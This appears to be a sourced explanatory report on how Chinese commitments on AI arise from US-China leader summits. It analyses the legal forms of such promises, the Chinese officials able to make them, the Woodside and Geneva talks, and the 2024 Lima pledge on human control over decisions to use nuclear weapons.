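# Leader-level summits and Chinese commitments on AI

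## What counts as a Chinese commitment, and who can make one

China and the United States lead the world in developing artificial intelligence, and most of what their governments have agreed about it has come out of meetings between Xi Jinping, China's leader, and an American president. Xi met Joe Biden at Woodside, California, in November 2023 and in Lima in November 2024. He met Donald Trump three times in 2026, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen. Lower-ranking officials have held talks around these summits. Each government publishes its own account of a summit, called a readout, and the two often differ.

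The pattern suggests the strong claim that leader-level summits are the only route to binding Chinese commitments on AI. This combines two claims. The first is that China commits itself on AI only when Xi meets a US president, which a single Chinese commitment from another setting would refute. The second is that what Xi promises at a summit binds China. Either could be true without the other. For example, summits might be the only source of Chinese promises on AI, but those promises might not bind China.

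People also use "binding" in two senses. A lawyer means that the state has an obligation under international law and commits a wrong if it breaks it. A journalist who writes that Beijing "committed" to something usually means roughly that the government said it would do it and probably will. Governments have broken treaties and have kept unwritten understandings for decades, so whether a commitment is legally binding does not determine whether a government will keep it. But the legal sense has definite rules, and those rules also bear on the word "only".

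### The legal forms a promise can take

The most formal kind of promise is a treaty, a written agreement by which states intend to create obligations under international law. A treaty can have any title, and many are called "agreements" or "protocols". The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out the general rules for making one. A person who signs for a state normally has to produce "full powers", a document from the state authorising them to do so. Article 7 exempts heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers, whose office allows them to perform every act involved in concluding a treaty. Ambassadors have a narrower exemption, which lets them adopt the text of a treaty with their host country, but they need further authority to commit their state to it.

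A political commitment can look much like a legally binding one on paper. Two governments negotiate a text, publish it as a joint statement or a memorandum, and may fully intend to honour it, but they do not mean it to be enforceable under international law. Breaking it may damage a government's reputation or bring retaliation, but it is not a legal wrong. Because the two kinds of text are hard to tell apart, the International Law Commission (2025), the UN body that drafts rules of international law, has a project on the problem. Its rapporteur for the project, Mathias Forteau, proposed six draft conclusions. On 5 June 2026 Fife (2026) presented five draft conclusions that the commission's drafting committee had provisionally adopted. According to a summary by the legal research centre ICLRC, the project aims to help states distinguish the two and would not turn political commitments into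 legal ones. No official test is finished yet, so lawyers infer what the governments intended from the wording and the circumstances.

Sometimes there is no shared text, and each government makes its own statement that more or less matches the others. Most summit readouts work this way. In April 1995, the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, including China, made separate statements to the Conference on Disarmament, giving assurances about the use of nuclear weapons against states that had none. Those states doubted that the statements bound anyone. The International Law Commission's *Guiding Principles applicable to unilateral declarations of States* (2006) supported their view, based on what the statements contained. The legal force of each statement depends on its own wording, and matching the others adds none.

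A government can also bind itself on its own. The leading authority is the *Nuclear Tests* ruling by the International Court of Justice (1974). Australia had asked the Court in May 1973 to stop French atmospheric nuclear tests over the South Pacific, and France refused to appear. During 1974 French leaders began to say publicly that that year's tests would be the last above ground. The president's office issued a communiqué on 8 June, the president repeated the point at a press conference on 25 July, and the defence minister confirmed it on 11 October. Australia's attorney-general thought this fell well short of a firm undertaking, but the Court found by nine votes to six that France had bound itself and that there was nothing left to decide.

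The Court reasoned that a public declaration creates a legal obligation if the state intends it to. No other state has to accept it, reply to it or give anything in exchange, and spoken words count as much as written ones. A head of state's public statements are acts of the state. The Court added that judges should read a statement narrowly when it restricts the state's freedom. The International Law Commission later put this limit more sharply, saying that the state must use clear and specific terms. It also concluded that a state cannot revoke such a declaration arbitrarily, and that whether a revocation is arbitrary depends on the declaration's terms, how far others relied on it and whether circumstances have fundamentally changed.

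By this standard, a document signed by both presidents might not bind China. Xi could bind it with one sentence at a press conference, but his intent to do so would be hard to show. The French statements specified a precise activity and when it would end, and several officials repeated them over months. A remark that AI should be safe has none of those features. Rubin, a legal scholar who wrote about the ruling, expected governments to consult the Court's formula whenever they considered issuing a declaration. If they do, the people who draft readouts know which words would create an obligation, and when they leave those words out, they probably do so deliberately. A court is unlikely to decide whether a statement is binding, since neither China nor the United States accepts the Court's compulsory jurisdiction.

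### Who can bind China

China's rules come from a 1990 statute on concluding treaties, *中华人民共和国缔结条约程序法* (1990), published by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The statute gives the president a small role. The State Council, China's cabinet, concludes treaties. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the legislature's permanent body, decides whether to ratify the important ones, and the president then ratifies them as it decided. Article 6 lets the premier and the foreign minister negotiate and sign without full powers, the document that authorizes a person to represent the state. Other ministers can do the same for agreements made in the name of their own ministry. Article 6 does not list the president, but he would not need full powers under the Vienna Convention either.

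The procedure also limits what a negotiator can concede. Before signature, the Foreign Ministry, or another ministry after consulting it, drafts the Chinese text and submits it to the State Council for a decision. If the talks require major changes, the draft goes back to the State Council. A ministry can approve an agreement within its own powers, unless the matter is of major importance or touches another ministry's field. China Justice Observer's *China Promulgates Regulations for Conclusion of International Treaties* describes further measures, in force since January 2023, on how the State Council and its departments take part in concluding treaties.

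After signature, the statute requires ratification of political treaties, such as those of peace or friendship, of treaties on borders, extradition or judicial assistance, and of any treaty that conflicts with Chinese law. It also requires ratification where the parties have agreed on it, and allows for "other" treaties that need it. The remaining agreements need at most the State Council's approval, and some need only to be filed. An AI agreement that did not conflict with Chinese law and that neither side treated as political could perhaps take effect without a vote in the legislature.

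China's premier or foreign minister could legally bind China to an AI agreement with the United States without a meeting of presidents, provided the State Council had approved the draft. The International Law Commission also lists heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers as competent to make binding declarations outside treaties, and accepts that other ministers may do so within their own fields if the state has authorised them. If Xi alone makes such promises in practice, the reason is how the Communist Party distributes power rather than a legal requirement.

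A Chinese minister's promise is not necessarily void under international law, even if he exceeded his authority by acting without Xi's approval. In November 1952 Colombia's foreign minister sent Venezuela a note about Venezuelan sovereignty over the Los Monjes archipelago. Colombia later set the note aside under its own law because the minister had lacked the authority to make such a commitment, but it did not contest the commitment's validity towards Venezuela. In practice, though, a Chinese minister who knows that Xi has not approved a promise is unlikely to make it.

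### Five levels of commitment

China and the United States have no treaty on AI, so classifying their statements about it by legal form alone would put nearly all of them in one category. A five-level scale separates the outcomes better. The examples below come from subjects other than AI.

1. Subject discussed. The leaders raise a topic and the readouts mention it, but nobody promises anything. Biden and Xi talked about Taiwan in Bali in November 2022, and each government's account restated its own position.
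2. Agreement to talk. The governments promise to hold meetings and leave the content open. At Mar-a-Lago in April 2017 Trump and Xi agreed on four standing dialogues, which covered security, the economy, law enforcement and cybersecurity, and social and cultural issues.
3. Principle stated by both sides. Each government affirms the same rule in public. In Beijing in June 1998 Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin both announced that their countries would not target strategic nuclear weapons at each other. Outsiders had no way to check.
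4. Agreed text or domestic legal act. The governments settle on common wording that sets out what each will do, or one of them issues an order or regulation at home. The trade truce between the two countries, which runs to 10 January 2027 according to The Rio Times' *China's Military Purge Explained for US Readers* (2026), works partly in the second way. In November 2025 China's Commerce Ministry carried out part of it by formally suspending several of its own export controls.
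5. Treaty. China acceded to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons in March 1992, after the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress had voted for it the previous December.

A summit that reaches only the second level has produced a promise to meet, but no promise about AI itself. Only a treaty is inherently binding. A leader's spoken statement of principle could also bind if it were as clear and specific as the French declarations. A domestic legal act binds companies and officials inside China, but Beijing can repeal it without anyone else's consent. The levels rank promises by their form, which is a poor guide to their effect, since a regulation that inspectors enforce may change more than a treaty that nobody monitors.

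### The Chinese actors

Xi Jinping is general secretary of the Communist Party, chairman of the Central Military Commission and president of the People's Republic. On paper, the general secretary answers to the Central Committee, the large body of senior Party members that usually meets once a year. At its session of 26 to 29 October 2026, Xi presented the report of the Politburo, the Party's top governing body, and the committee "fully affirmed" the Politburo's work, including diplomacy, according to Xinhua's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026). The presidency gives Xi his standing as head of state under the Vienna Convention, but it is the weakest of the three posts within China. Observers widely expect him to win a fourth five-year term as Party leader in about a year, according to NPR's *China elevates a military general to the Politburo* (2026).

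The Foreign Ministry, headed by Wang Yi, is a department of the State Council and answers to the premier, Li Qiang. It manages the practical side of treaties, from drafting to the exchange of documents, and its diplomats speak for China in most talks with other governments.

Wang also directs the office of the Party's Central Foreign Affairs Commission, which Xi chairs. The commission sets the direction of foreign policy, and its office prepares the decisions and coordinates the ministries. China's 2023 Foreign Relations Law has a chapter on who holds which powers in foreign affairs (Dezan Shira & Associates, *Foreign Relations Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2023). The law assigns policy-making to a central leading body for foreign affairs, meaning this commission. Wang's signature carries legal weight because he is foreign minister, but his political influence comes more from his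 Party office and his seat on the Politburo.

The Commerce Ministry, another department of the State Council, administers China's export controls and supplies many of its trade negotiators. He Lifeng, a vice premier and Politburo member, ranks above the ministry in the talks with Washington and leads the regular economic and trade consultations with the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. The official AI dialogue of 2026 has met under those consultations. He Lifeng answers to the premier in the government and to Xi in the Party. Neither the Vienna Convention nor the 1990 statute exempts a vice premier from producing full powers, so he would need written authority to sign a treaty.

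The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) is the State Council's planning agency. It drafts the five-year plans, reviews large investments, and helps make policy on data centres and the AI industry. It too answers to the premier. He Lifeng ran it until 2023.

The armed forces, the People's Liberation Army, answer to the Party, not the State Council. The Central Military Commission commands them and has both a Party version and a state version, as Infobae's *Xi Jinping amplía la purga de generales de alto rango en China* (2026) explains. Xi chairs both. The commission had seven members in 2022. On 28 August 2026 the legislature removed two generals, Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, whom the army's newspaper accused of undermining Xi's authority, according to Mahmud's *China removes 2 top generals from highest military body* (2026). That left Xi and one general, Zhang Shengmin, who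 joined the Politburo in October. The Defence Ministry, which is under the State Council, mainly handles contacts with foreign militaries and commands no troops. The premier or the foreign minister could legally bind China to a promise about military AI, but only Xi's commission could order the armed forces to keep it.

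## Woodside and Geneva, 2023–2024: an agreement to talk and the one meeting that followed

Biden and Xi met at Woodside on 15 November 2023, the week that leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) gathered in nearby San Francisco. It was their second meeting in person as presidents, a year after the first. Their governments had never held official talks devoted to AI. Some people expected the presidents to ban certain military uses of AI, others little more than an agreement to talk.

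### Expectations before the summit

Henry Kissinger, a former US secretary of state, and Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, made the case for a conversation between the presidents. On 13 October, Kissinger and Allison (2023) argued in *The Path to AI Arms Control* that only the United States and China could train the most advanced AI models, and that this gave them a short period in which to agree on guidelines. Their model was nuclear arms control. Washington and Moscow had found, while racing each other, that both gained from keeping nuclear weapons away from terrorists and other states, and they later limited their own arsenals by treaty. Kissinger and Allison thought AI would be harder to control because private companies build it, inspectors cannot count it as they count missiles, and it develops too fast for negotiations that last decades.

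Kissinger and Allison proposed starting with a private conversation between the American and Chinese presidents at or just after the APEC meeting, which makes some sense if there is no time for decades of negotiation. Each president would explain how he judged the risks, what his country was doing to prevent catastrophic uses, and how it kept its companies from exporting dangers to others. The presidents would then create an advisory group of American and Chinese scientists, modelled on Track II talks, which are unofficial and whose members cannot commit their governments. Formal negotiations would follow and might lead to an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Kissinger and Allison did not ask for a pledge at the first meeting. They thought no great power had ever given up a technology that it feared a rival might use against it.

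A few days before the summit, the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that the presidents were about to pledge something much bigger, a ban on AI in autonomous weapons such as drones and in the control and deployment of nuclear warheads. *Biden, Xi set to pledge ban on AI in autonomous weapons*, by Patrick, Magnier and Wang, cited two unnamed sources. BNN Bloomberg (2023) repeated the story but attributed it only to the Post, so it added no evidence.

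American officials were telling reporters to expect less. In the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials* (2023), held on 9 November, they ruled out many outcomes, and when a reporter asked about AI, an official said only that it might come up. Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI 'risk and safety' talks with China* (2023) reported that Matt Murray, the US official responsible for APEC, did not expect an "agreement" on AI. Bishop (2023) wrote in *Xi-Biden meeting expectations and propaganda preparations*, an issue of his China newsletter, that a pledge would shock him. He had heard of a possible working group, which Beijing also wanted to use to complain about American technology controls. The day before the summit, people familiar with the plans predicted a formal channel for talks, according to Semafor's *U.S. and China will likely set up a channel for talks*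 (2023).

The nuclear part of the rumoured ban was more plausible than the part about weapons in general. Bonnie Glaser, a China specialist at the German Marshall Fund, told Breaking Defense that the White House was interested in limiting AI in nuclear command, and China had shown signs of being receptive. But Washington had recently cut a passage on human control of nuclear weapons from its own non-binding declaration on military AI because it feared the passage would keep other countries from signing.

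A ban on AI in autonomous weapons would have required both armed forces to give up capabilities they already had. Mark MacCarthy of the Brookings Institution told Semafor that both countries had long used autonomous drones and would probably not stop just because AI was now running them. China also defines autonomous weapons unusually narrowly, as only those systems that no human can oversee or switch off once they are running. Beijing could therefore have endorsed a ban under that definition and kept nearly everything its military might want to build. Breaking Defense found no sign that either government would accept a binding restriction, and noted that under US law a president arguably cannot agree to one without Congress.

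Lower-level approaches had apparently gone badly before. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Semafor that from what he had heard, the United States had proposed talks on military AI several times and had "gotten burned", because American diplomats felt the Chinese side was not engaging seriously. His account is second-hand and gives only the American view. But when Semafor asked the Chinese embassy about talks on AI, its spokesman pointed to discussions among think tanks and experts, which suggests there was no official channel.

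### What the presidents announced

The presidents announced no ban. At his press conference after the meeting, Biden listed three results: renewed cooperation on counternarcotics, renewed military contacts, and a plan to bring the two countries' experts together "to discuss risk and safety issues" in AI (White House, *Remarks by President Biden in a Press Conference*, 2023). He gave no date and did not say which experts he meant.

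The two readouts describe this result differently. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), the leaders affirmed the need to address the dangers of advanced AI and to "improve AI safety through U.S.-China government talks". According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023), they agreed to "promote and strengthen dialogue and cooperation" in various areas, "including China-U.S. government talks on AI".

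The American and Chinese accounts of the agreement have only the government talks in common. In the American account, the talks are about the risks of advanced AI systems and are meant to make AI safer. The Chinese account does not mention AI risk or safety. In it, Xi names AI, alongside climate change, as a field of common interest and lists it among areas for cooperation. The Chinese account also says that Biden offered to strengthen cooperation on AI, an offer that is not in the White House version.

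This is an agreement to talk, the second level on the five-level scale. The third level, a principle, requires each government to state the principle publicly. The American wording might qualify, since it says both leaders affirmed that the risks need attention, but Beijing did not publicly state this in November 2023. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2023) called the result a "modest deliverable" and noted that neither the form nor the substance of the talks was clear.

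Both readouts already addressed the dispute over computer chips. Since October 2022 the United States had restricted sales of high-end AI chips to China. In the Chinese readout, Xi objects to American export controls, investment screening and sanctions, and says that stifling China's technological progress is an attempt to contain the country. In the American readout, Biden promises to continue preventing the use of advanced US technology against American security. Neither readout connects these passages with the AI talks.

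According to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the presidents also instructed their teams to follow up on what they had agreed. Officials therefore had a mandate from both leaders to hold talks on AI, but the leaders left the date, participants and agenda to them.

### Six months of preparation

The talks took place on 14 May 2024, almost six months after Woodside. Officials discussed the agenda several times in between, according to *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on 'risks'* (Han, 2024). Biden and Xi discussed AI again in a phone call on 2 April (NY1, 2024). Later that month, Secretary of State Antony Blinken and Foreign Minister Wang Yi agreed to hold the first round, according to *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*, a Reuters report carried by CNBC Africa.

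Both governments announced the meeting on 13 May, with different agendas. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) gave the subject as how each government understood the risks of advanced AI systems and tried to address them. Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024) reported a longer list from the Chinese Foreign Ministry: the technological risks of AI, global governance, and "other issues of respective concern", a phrase that allowed either side to bring up anything, including chips.

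White House officials had briefed reporters anonymously on the Friday before the talks. They wanted them "focused on risk and safety", with an emphasis on advanced systems, according to Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024). Each side would explain its domestic approach and how it defined "risk" and "safety", Han reported, and the two would exchange views on international governance. The officials were not seeking any particular result and expected no joint statement. The two sides would not discuss technical collaboration or joint work on frontier research. America's technology protection policies, which include the chip controls, were "not up for negotiation", although the United States was open to a channel for discussing them. Asked whether the United States would prioritize AI and nuclear weapons, an official expected the talks to cover the full range of risks but would not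 prejudge specifics, according to CNBC Africa.

Beijing's aims are harder to establish, because it gave no comparable briefing. The Institute for China-America Studies, a Washington think tank that Han quotes, thought Washington mainly wanted to manage the development of high-risk frontier models, while Beijing would have preferred to discuss developing AI together. If so, American officials had ruled out China's preferred topic before the Geneva meeting. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment thought Beijing still had reason to attend, because it could gain insight and influence and present itself as a responsible power in international governance.

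An American official described a similar motive for Washington. He told reporters that the United States would have more credibility with much of the world on AI safety if other countries saw it "engaging seriously" with China. Both governments therefore stood to gain from holding the meeting, whatever the outcome.

### The meeting in Geneva

Tarun Chhabra and Seth Center led the American delegation. Chhabra was the senior director for technology and national security on the National Security Council (NSC), the president's foreign policy staff, and Center was the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology. The other delegates came from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department.

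Yang Tao, who headed the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side, so its leader's field was regional relations rather than technology. The department's statement, translated by the newsletter Geopolitechs, lists participants from five other bodies: the Ministry of Science and Technology, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the Cyberspace Administration (the internet regulator), the NDRC (the planning agency), and the office of the Party's Central Foreign Affairs Commission. The American list of Chinese participants matches the statement.

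Neither delegation included defence ministry or military officials, so nobody in Geneva could speak for the people who would use AI in war. American officials still planned to object to China's military and security uses of AI. Han reported that Zhao did not expect much discussion of military AI. Zhao thought that China's policy community favoured limits on AI in nuclear systems but that the leadership found the topic politically unappealing.

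China's Commerce Ministry was also absent. The US Commerce Department, which administers the American chip controls, did attend. Chinese officials could complain to it about those controls, but it was not allowed to negotiate.

The two governments published separate accounts of the meeting. The White House issued the American one, *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), on 15 May, under the same title as its earlier announcement. According to the statement, the two sides had a "candid and constructive discussion" of how each approaches AI safety, and the United States stressed that AI must be safe, secure and trustworthy if people are to benefit from it. The United States also raised concerns about "the misuse of AI, including by the PRC". Keaten and Chan (2024) noted in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* that Watson gave no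 examples.

China described the exchange as deep, professional and constructive. Its delegates asked for the United Nations to take the leading role in governing AI, which Keaten and Chan thought could sideline the United States. The delegates also took "a stern stance" on American restrictions and pressure over AI, a complaint Bishop had predicted six months earlier.

The Chinese statement ends by saying that both sides recognised AI's risks as well as its opportunities and reaffirmed their commitment to carrying out what the presidents had agreed in San Francisco. Watson's statement has no equivalent passage. In it, only the United States affirms the need to keep lines of communication open. The point about risks is closer to the American position than anything in China's Woodside readout, but it is too general to require anything of either government. After Geneva the two countries were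 still at the second level.

### The second round that did not happen

CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), which the Chinese government posted on its English-language site, treats the Geneva meeting as the first session of a standing dialogue. The White House simply called the meeting "talks".

The subject came up again when Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, met Wang Yi in Beijing on 27 and 28 August. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024), they agreed on a second round of government talks on AI "at an appropriate time". The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting* (2024) says they discussed "progress and next steps" on the Woodside commitments, including AI safety and risk, but does not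 mention a second round. Sullivan met Xi the next day, and the White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* again lists AI among the Woodside commitments still to be implemented.

No second round followed before Biden left office. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at the NSC under Biden, called Geneva the only such dialogue of that presidency. When Biden reviewed the results of Woodside with Xi in Lima in November 2024, he said that military leaders were "now regularly talking" but spoke of AI in the past tense, saying that the two countries had brought their experts together (White House, *Remarks by President Biden and President Xi Jinping*, 2024).

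### Why Geneva produced so little

McGuire blames the Chinese delegation. In his account, Washington sent leading technical experts who set out the greatest shared risks, while Beijing sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. He concludes that China treats AI safety talks as a way to get American technology. He has inside knowledge, but he is describing his own government's team. He wrote the piece ahead of the 2026 Beijing summit to argue that Washington should tighten export controls while it talks to Beijing.

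The published lists support him only in part. A regional diplomat did lead the Chinese side, and its statement does include the complaint. But the Cyberspace Administration and the science and industry ministries also attended, and all three help regulate and promote AI in China. Nobody has published the names and qualifications of the people they sent, so the complaint about diplomats is hard to check. The mismatch may also go back to Woodside. Biden had promised a meeting of experts, China had promised government talks in its readout, and each side sent roughly the kind of delegation it had announced. Another explanation, from a commentary in Project Syndicate, is that the American delegation reflected how Washington handles AI at home. The US government has broad powers over AI in national security and leaves most other uses to the regulators of particular industries, so an NSC official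 was a natural choice to lead.

Different delegates would probably not have reached an agreement either, because the presidents had not asked for one and Yang Tao's instruction was to hold talks. A text on AI would have affected the work of every institution in his delegation, so the State Council would have had to approve a draft first. A department head would very likely not have improvised one. The Americans were no freer to negotiate on chips, the subject on which Beijing most wanted progress.

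The two presidents ordered the military contacts on the same day as the AI talks, but the military contacts began sooner. Before Woodside, American officials had raised the subject in nearly every conversation with their Chinese counterparts, whom one American official described as "reluctant" in the White House briefing. The two countries' top generals then spoke by telephone in December, and defence officials held the annual Defense Policy Coordination Talks at the Pentagon on 9 January 2024, according to Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* (2024). The Pentagon talks took place 55 days after the summit, and the AI talks 181 days after it.

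Xi's agreement restarted military talks within weeks, after lower-ranking Americans had asked for them without success. But the instruction on military talks was also far more specific than the one on AI. Both readouts named the military talks that would resume, and these already had a format and regular participants, while officials had to create the AI talks.

The presidents also agreed to telephone calls between theatre commanders, the officers in charge of forces in a region, but these took longer to arrange than the Geneva meeting. In late August 2024, more than nine months later, both governments still described the first call as yet to happen. In its Woodside readout, the White House described the calls as resuming. China left them out of its list of things to resume and wrote that the two sides had agreed to "conduct" them. If Beijing regarded the calls as new, they fit a fairly consistent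 pattern in which a leader's order restarted existing channels quickly, while new ones took most of a year or stalled. A few cases from a single summit cannot prove this, and Beijing may simply have cared less about some items than others.

Some analysts do not regard Geneva as a failure. *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), from the Singapore institute RSIS, describes a meeting of mid-level officials who never aimed at substantive outcomes but still set an important precedent. China-US Focus (2024) reported that the lack of decisions was expected and that both governments were satisfied with exchanging views. American officials had ruled out results in a briefing several days earlier, which supports this reading. However, officials who expect to get nothing also have good reason to promise nothing, so the briefing does not show whether they were being modest or realistic. In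 either case, it would be unfair to fault them for not producing a joint statement that they had said would not come.

A first meeting without results is normal if a second one follows, but none did, which weakens this view. The Pacific Forum, a research institute in Hawaii, had expected the working groups agreed around Woodside to fill the 2024 calendar with consultations, but the AI talks took up only one day that year.

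The chip controls are the most obvious explanation for the lack of a second meeting. Chinese officials raised them at Woodside and Geneva, and in Beijing in August Wang urged Sullivan to end the "suppression" of China in trade and technology. Sullivan answered that the United States would keep taking the steps it thought necessary. *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quoted experts who blamed American "hegemony" for undermining cooperation. Washington had little reason to schedule another day of complaints about a policy it would not discuss changing, and Beijing had little reason to expect a better result.

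But the controls did not make Beijing refuse to meet. Only Beijing's readout of the conversation in which Wang complained records an agreement on a second round. This fits both McGuire's claim that China had long wanted such a dialogue for its own purposes and the simpler explanation that agreeing to talk "at an appropriate time" did not commit Beijing to anything specific. The American silence about a second round could mean that Sullivan had not agreed to one, or that his staff saw no point in announcing a meeting without a date. The US presidential election was then less than ten weeks away, and a Chinese official could reasonably have preferred to wait for the result.

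## Lima, November 2024: human control over the use of nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, eleven days after Donald Trump won the US presidential election, Biden and Xi met during the APEC summit in Lima for the last time as presidents. They agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. China had never made that statement before, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2024).

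### The wording

The White House devoted one sentence of its readout to the pledge, writing that Biden and Xi had affirmed a need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

China published two accounts of the meeting. The Foreign Ministry's readout has nearly the same sentence as the American one, and the newsletter Pekingnology reprints the two readouts side by side in *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima*. On 17 November the ministry's spokesperson added a longer account, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which lists the pledge among the meeting's "common understandings". The three passages on AI compare as follows.

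| Subject | American readout | Chinese readout | Chinese spokesperson's overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk and safety | "address the risks of AI systems, improve AI safety" | Nothing | "deal with risks of AI systems, make AI safer" |
| Cooperation | "promote AI for good for all" | "promote AI for good and for all" | "promote AI for good and for all" |
| Nuclear weapons | Leaders "affirmed the need" for human control | Presidents "stressed the need" for human control | Presidents "affirmed the need" for human control |
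| Military AI | Develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner" | Nothing | "adopt a prudent and responsible attitude" in developing it |

The spokesperson's overview makes the same points as the American readout in the same order, and the wording differs about as much as two translations of one text would, so officials had almost certainly agreed on the whole passage. China's main readout contains only part of it, including the nuclear pledge but omitting that Xi also affirmed the need to address AI's risks.

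The difference between "affirmed" and "stressed" probably means little. In the Chinese-language report by Han and Yang of the state news agency Xinhua, the presidents "affirm" (*queren*) the need for cooperation, and the same sentence says they "should" (*ying*) maintain human control. The Chinese phrase about human control is also slightly ambiguous. It can mean that humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons, or that the two countries keep to a decision that humans control the weapons' use. China's official English versions use the first meaning.

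None of these versions mentions AI in the nuclear clause itself, so the reader has to infer it from the surrounding lines, which are all about AI. Xinhua's short English item *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024) specified that humans "instead of AI" should have control. Without those words the pledge is slightly broader, because it would also cover a simple automatic trigger that nobody would call AI.

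Both governments stated the same principle in public, which puts Lima on the third level of the five-level scale, one step above Woodside. It falls short of the fourth level because the statement does not specify what either country will do. The statement is also unlikely to bind China legally, because affirming a need is weaker than undertaking to act. Jake Sullivan later used stronger terms in the PBS interview *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China, the U.S* (2026), saying that the two countries had agreed to "ensure" that the decision to use nuclear weapons would never pass to an AI. Neither government had published a promise in that form.

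### Where the sentence came from

France, the United Kingdom and the United States endorsed human control over the use of nuclear weapons before China did. In July 2022 they submitted a working paper, *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), to a conference reviewing the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. Their commitment was wider than the Lima sentence. As quoted in Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon*, they would "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions about the use of nuclear weapons. The United States made much the same commitment for itself that year in its Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's periodic statement of nuclear policy.

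Sullivan's arms control proposals of June 2023 called for other nuclear powers to join in keeping "a human in the loop" for nuclear command, according to Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*. The article also noted that Chinese officials had so far refused even to discuss limits on their nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi set up no formal talks on the subject at Woodside that November. According to Lawfare, Biden's aides told the New York Times that Sullivan would keep discussing it with Wang Yi.

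Sullivan told PBS that he and Wang, his Chinese counterpart, had prepared the proposal for AI talks that the presidents approved at Woodside. At the end of his Beijing visit in August 2024, Sullivan (2024) said he had held four meetings with Wang since May 2023. AI was one of many topics at these meetings, which covered the whole relationship, from Taiwan to Ukraine.

On 2 May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, publicly urged China and Russia to match the Western declarations, as Torode (2024) reported in *US official urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI, control*. Dean said such a statement would be very welcome "in a P5 context", meaning among the five permanent members of the Security Council, all of which have nuclear weapons. China's defence ministry did not immediately answer Torode's request for comment. According to Fox News, Dean also told reporters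 that Washington "would never defer a decision on nuclear employment to AI".

The Geneva talks on AI took place twelve days later, and accounts differ on whether the delegates discussed nuclear weapons. The Washington Times (2024) reported in June that at Geneva China had rejected limits on AI in its nuclear forces. Its source was Tarun Chhabra, who had led the American delegation, but the newspaper paraphrased him on this point and quoted him directly only on American policy. A later VOV World report, *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*, said that the talks were not believed to have touched on nuclear decision-making. Chhabra's account probably deserves more weight because he attended the talks, though a Chinese refusal to discuss the subject could explain both reports.

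At the conference where Chhabra spoke, Deputy Secretary of State Kurt Campbell was more hopeful. He thought China would not discuss limits on the size of its arsenal but might talk about AI, because both countries understood "on some level" the problems it posed for nuclear command. According to The Washington Times, the United States also wanted to agree with China on how to rank the risks of military AI and to exchange information on how each side tests its systems. Neither aim appears in the Lima readouts.

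In September 2024, two months before Xi endorsed human control in Lima, officials from nearly 100 countries met in Seoul for a summit on military AI. Their closing document called for human control and involvement in "all actions" concerning the use of nuclear weapons. About 60 countries endorsed it, according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024). China took part in the summit but did not sign, Fortune (2024) reported.

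### What changed between Seoul and Lima

A reporter in Lima put this question to Sullivan, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024). He replied, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today." He left the reporter to infer the rest and declined to speak for China's decision-making.

The Lima text covered only "the decision" to use nuclear weapons. The Western powers had earlier promised human control over the actions that inform and execute that decision, and the Seoul document referred to "all actions". Beijing may therefore have accepted a narrower promise without changing its mind about the broader one. Sullivan does not explain in his accounts who proposed the shorter wording. The Seoul document also dealt with many other military uses of AI, so China may have stayed out for reasons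 unrelated to nuclear weapons.

Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, gives two reasons for China's hesitation: Beijing is generally sceptical of American proposals for reducing risk, and an agreement with Washington would show a difference between China and Russia, which had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies. These reasons do not explain why agreeing had become less awkward for China by November. A bilateral summit may have made it easier, since Russia was not taking part and Xi could present the pledge as an understanding between two great powers instead of a Western text that he had signed late.

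After Woodside, Lawfare had suggested a psychological explanation called reactive devaluation, the tendency to value a proposal less when an adversary makes it. The United States had already accepted the rule on its own, so it had nothing new to offer in return, and Chinese officials may have wondered why Washington wanted the deal so badly.

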